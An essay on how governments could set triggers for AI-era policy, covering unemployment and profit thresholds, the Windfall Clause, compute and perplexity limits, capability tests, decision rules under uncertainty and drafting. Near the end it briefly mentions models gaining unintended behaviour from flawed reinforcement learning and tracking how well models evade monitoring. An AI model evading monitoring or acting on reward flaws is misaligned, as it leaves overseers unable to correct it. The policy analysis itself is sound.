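The unemployment rate can stay low when people lose their jobs, because it doesn't count those who give up looking for work. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, suggests that hiring and participation might be better measures for this reason. Suppose that out of 100 adults, 62 have jobs and 3 are looking for one, so unemployment is 3/65, or 4.6%. Then six people lose their jobs. If all six look for new ones, unemployment rises to 9/65, or 13.8%. If five of them give up, it rises only to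 4/60, or 6.7%. Unemployment would pass Anthropic's 10% level in the first case but not in the second.

The unemployment rate also can't show whether job losses are temporary, because 10% unemployment would look the same in the first months either way. Anthropic thinks that some measures suited to a short shock could do harm if demand for human labour has fallen permanently, because those measures tie income more closely to employment.

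Some preparations shouldn't wait for a trigger. A $1,000 deposit that earns 7% a year is worth about $3,900 after 20 years but $1,400 after five, so Anthropic wants the investment accounts to start before any disruption is visible. It also wants states to modernise the computer systems that pay unemployment benefits. During the pandemic, many states took months to implement emergency extensions, and a faster trigger would not have helped them.

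OpenAI had made a similar proposal in April 2026, without numbers. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes cash, training and wage insurance that would expand automatically "when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". OpenAI describes its ideas as early and exploratory in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). *Policy Analysis*, a critical commentary, raises the question of who would define the measures of displacement. The level of the threshold matters just as much. A threshold of 6% unemployment would start the extra support in a fairly mild downturn, while a 12% threshold would not have started it after the 2008 financial crisis, when unemployment peaked at 10%.

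Critics don't want AI companies to make that choice. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the economist Lucia Velasco, who calls OpenAI the most interested party in the debate but thinks its paper deserves to be taken seriously. *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* (Nemitz, 2026) argues that the companies that stand to profit most from AI have a basic conflict of interest when they help write its rules. The same objection applies to Anthropic's tiers. An AI company might well favour a low threshold for taxpayer-funded support and a high one for taxes on itself.

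The phrase "AI-driven disruption" creates a further problem, because somebody would have to prove that AI caused the job losses. Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* argues that Congress should instead expand programmes that help all unemployed workers. It cites Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, as an example of overly narrow eligibility rules. Without a test of cause, an ordinary recession could trigger the support. For income support, at least, that kind of false alarm does little harm, because people who lose their jobs in a recession need the money too.

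### Taxes and the sharing of gains

Taxes can respond to data that arrive more slowly. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba's plan for the OpenAI Foundation's grants, suggests that tax rates or dividends could adjust to indicators such as labour's share of income, job displacement or extraordinary returns.

A rate that adjusts gradually also reduces the effect of errors in the data. Suppose a tax on AI profits rises by one percentage point for every point by which labour's share of income falls below 60%. If statisticians later revise labour's share from 55.0% to 55.3%, the correct tax rate changes from 5% to 4.7%. If the law instead imposed a 10% tax whenever labour's share was below 55.2%, the same revision would cancel the whole tax.

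The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, also uses a sliding scale. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous relative to gross world product (GWP). Companies might agree because they think such profits are unlikely, so the promise costs them little when they make it.

For example, suppose a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. With gross world product at $118 trillion, the company would start paying once its profits passed $118 billion. If it earned $2 trillion in a year, it would owe 1% of $1,062 billion plus 20% of $820 billion, or about $175 billion.

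This arrangement avoids the hardest problem of growth thresholds, which is deciding how to value cheap computing at old prices. Profits and world output are both measured in current prices, so if all prices double, the threshold doubles too. The figures arrive late, but the company can wait for them before paying.

AI could transform the economy without triggering the Windfall Clause, because the clause measures how concentrated profits are and they might be spread across many companies. If 50 companies each earned 0.09% of GWP, together they would make about $5.3 trillion a year and owe nothing. A company close to the threshold could also avoid paying by splitting in two, unless the contract counted related companies together. If competition drove the price of AI down to its cost, most of the gains would go to customers and there might be no windfall to share.

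### Signals that come before output

A trigger for safety measures needs information about AI systems or about what people expect from them. Some plans limit development well before economic growth becomes fast. Windfall Trust describes one such plan from the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China cap access to computing power and growth still reaches 50% in 2032. If a law imposed that cap only after growth reached 30%, there would be little time to use the cap.

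AI companies already use ability tests in their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve companies that have published such policies. METR's original 2024 review found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises to add safeguards or to stop.

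Some of these thresholds concern AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) sets its "critical" level at either an AI researcher better than the best people, or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second test closely resembles an economic growth threshold because it has a multiple, a baseline year and a waiting period. People could also disagree about how much improvement counts as a generation. If research ran at five times its 2024 speed and OpenAI waited six months to confirm it, AI would advance during the wait by as much as it would in 30 months at the 2024 pace.

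*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that both versions of the test come too late and that nobody can measure them properly. It proposes a halt when METR's "time horizon" passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This test is more definite, but the result depends on which tasks METR includes. A system might manage two-month programming projects long before it could run a two-month biology experiment.

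Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. According to Epoch AI, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law. Developers now get much of their progress from later stages of training and from giving models more time to reason. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most planned AI laws relied on the older pattern, in which pretraining dominated.

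Better methods also let companies do more with the same compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A 10^26 threshold would therefore have missed some of the world's most capable systems.

Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, could reveal what investors expect. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if people expected to be much richer soon, they would want to borrow more and save less now, which would push rates up. If people expected to die soon, they would also save less. In a simple model where a doubling of consumption is always worth the same to a person, the real rate r satisfies

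1 + r = (1 + ρ) / E[1 / (1 + g)]

where ρ is impatience, g is growth in consumption and E means the expected value. With ρ at 1% and certain growth of 3%, the rate is 4.0%. If investors see a 10% chance of 30% growth, it rises to 6.2%.

Markets update these rates every day, and no AI company could easily manipulate them. But a rise of two points can have many other causes. Between late 2021 and late 2023, the real yield on ten-year American government bonds rose by more than three points, largely because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. A government also can't tell from a rise whether investors expect riches or disaster, which call for very different policies. And investors may be wrong about AI.

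### Perplexity as a speed limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed another early measure in November. Pachocki wants AI companies to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which in this case is ln 4, or about 1.39.

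Pachocki chose perplexity on the grounds that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Kaplan (2026) summarises the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

OpenAI also published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own unreleased code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. World output showed no comparable change, so perplexity gives some information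 that GDP doesn't.

However, the multiple of seven depends on a very low baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. An anonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If loss had fallen by 0.05 a year before 2026, recent progress would be only about three times as fast as before. The date that a "tenfold growth" test gives for the Industrial Revolution also depends on the baseline.

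Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's proposal but raised three objections to a limit based on loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports them in detail. The main one is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward it for solving problems. Kaplan compared OpenAI models on a composite score of ability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) also gives figures from the comparison.

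| Model | Loss compared with GPT-4o | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that loss looks worse while the finished model is just as capable. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. This is a particularly bad case of Goodhart's law, because trying to meet the target could make AI more dangerous.

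Perplexity also has a weighting problem, because the loss on a test text is a weighted average of the losses on its parts. Suppose a new model's loss on code falls from 1.0 to 0.7, while its loss on ordinary prose stays at 2.0. Total loss falls from 1.20 to 0.96 if the test is 80% code, but only from 1.80 to 1.74 if it is 20% code. Measured progress is four times as large on the first test, although the model is the same. Historians who gave cotton too much weight made the same kind of error.

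Mowshowitz adds that companies split text into tokens differently, which makes loss per token hard to compare between them. Calculating loss per character would remove much of this difference but wouldn't settle where to set the limit. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, so a company that adopts a limit today can't know which abilities it rules out.

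Some of these problems are tolerable if companies use perplexity together with other measures, as Pachocki intends. An unnamed METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity a much better guide than compute, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Kaplan would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each would need its own test and defence against gaming.

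### How sure does a government need to be?

No signal is certain, so a government has to decide how much doubt to accept. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this. Suppose acting costs C and prevents a loss of L if the feared event happens. Acting is worthwhile on average if the probability p of the event satisfies

p > C / L

If income support costs $50 billion and would prevent $500 billion of hardship in a transition, the government should provide it once the probability of a transition exceeds 10%.

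To apply the rule, it has to turn a signal into a probability. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a transition is under way. An index gives a signal in 60% of real transitions and a false alarm in 2% of other cases. Then

P(transition | signal) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.030 / 0.049 ≈ 61%

A signal from the index raises the probability from 5% to 61%, which is more than enough to justify the income support. Without a signal, the probability falls to 0.020 / 0.951, or about 2%.

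These figures also show that the index can change the decision only if a precaution costs between about 2% and 61% of the loss it prevents. A precaution that costs 1% of the loss is worth taking even without a signal, because the chance of the loss is still about 2%. One that costs 80% isn't worth taking even after a signal, because the chance is then only about 61%.

Many safety measures are inexpensive precautions. Testing a model before release, for example, costs far less than a catastrophe would, so the government should require it without waiting for any index. Whether to halt AI development is harder to decide, because a halt could delay cures and other benefits for years. People who disagree about a halt often disagree about how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, and better economic data would do little to settle either question.

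Delay weakens the case for acting because it reduces the loss that a government can still prevent. Suppose the $50 billion programme would have prevented $500 billion of hardship at the start, but only $70 billion by the time the signal arrives. The required probability rises from 10% to 71%, so the signal's 61% probability no longer justifies the programme. For an irreversible disaster, the preventable loss may have fallen to zero, in which case no probability would justify acting.

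False alarms matter a great deal when transitions are rare. If the index gave false alarms in 10% of cases instead of 2%, a signal would raise the probability of a transition only to 24%. Checking the index more often also makes a false alarm more likely. If each monthly check had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 22%.

All these inputs are guesses. Nobody has seen enough AI transitions to know that an index detects 60% of them, and even the Sahm rule, which had a perfect record on past recessions, gave a false alarm in 2024. The calculation is still useful because a government has to write down its guesses to do it, and other people can then see which guesses the decision depends on.

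### One index, several indicators or a panel

A government could combine its evidence into a composite index, keep the indicators separate, or ask experts to judge. A composite gives one clear number, but a rise in output could hide a fall in wages.

Separate indicators avoid this, and requiring several to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. The table assumes three indicators with independent errors, each as accurate as the index in the previous example.

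| Rule for acting | Transitions detected | False alarms | Probability of a transition after a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 60% | 2% | 61% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 5.9% | 46% |
| At least two of three | 65% | 0.1% | 97% |
| All three | 22% | Under 0.001% | Over 99% |

In every column, requiring two out of three indicators works better than relying on a single one. Real indicators are less independent, since a recession would affect unemployment, wages and hiring together. If a shock that has nothing to do with AI set off all three indicators in another 1% of cases, the probability after a two-out-of-three signal would fall from 97% to about 75%.

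Indicators of AI's ability can give different results even when they are all accurate. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress on four measures and found it on three. The fourth is based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies had not focused their recent training on tasks like those in the test. A rule that required all four measures to accelerate would not have been triggered.

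An expert panel can consider causes and notice things that nobody thought to measure, but it can be slow. The economists who officially date American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. In 2020, they took about four months. Their job is to get the date right for the historical record. A panel with a legal deadline could work faster but would make more mistakes.

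A panel also needs access to evidence and freedom to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its broad conclusions. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations remained quite unsure how to interpret it.

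For income support, an automatic rule based on separate indicators seems best, because speed matters and mistakes can be reversed. For limits on AI development, it makes more sense for the indicators to trigger a review by a panel. The law could give the panel a deadline of, say, 30 days and impose a temporary pause on the largest new training runs if the panel missed it. Without this default, anyone who wanted to prevent a decision could do so by delaying the panel.

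### Writing the trigger

A well-written trigger leaves as little as possible to argue about later. A law taxing AI profits might read: "The tax applies from 1 July 2031 if the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2031 shows that world output, weighted at market exchange rates, grew by more than 10% in 2030." Because the law names one publication and one set of exchange rates, later revisions and changes of base year can't affect the result.

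The index's publisher should be independent of whoever pays or benefits. No single government controls the IMF's world total, although the IMF relies on national statistics. No independent body publishes a perplexity index yet. One could keep a secret collection of new text, test every company's models on it and publish the results per character. Keeping the text secret would stop companies from training on it, but the body would also need to check that they submitted the models they actually use.

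The law should specify a fallback if the figure isn't published, perhaps the next edition of the same report. It should also fix the method of calculation in advance and schedule reviews. In the example, the law might require the legislature to reconsider the 10% threshold and the choice of data every five years.

Reviews would be risky if the law expired automatically after five years, because AI companies could lobby against renewing it just as growth was speeding up. If the law stayed in force until the legislature replaced it, an outdated threshold might survive for decades, but companies that wanted to change the threshold would have to argue for a better one.
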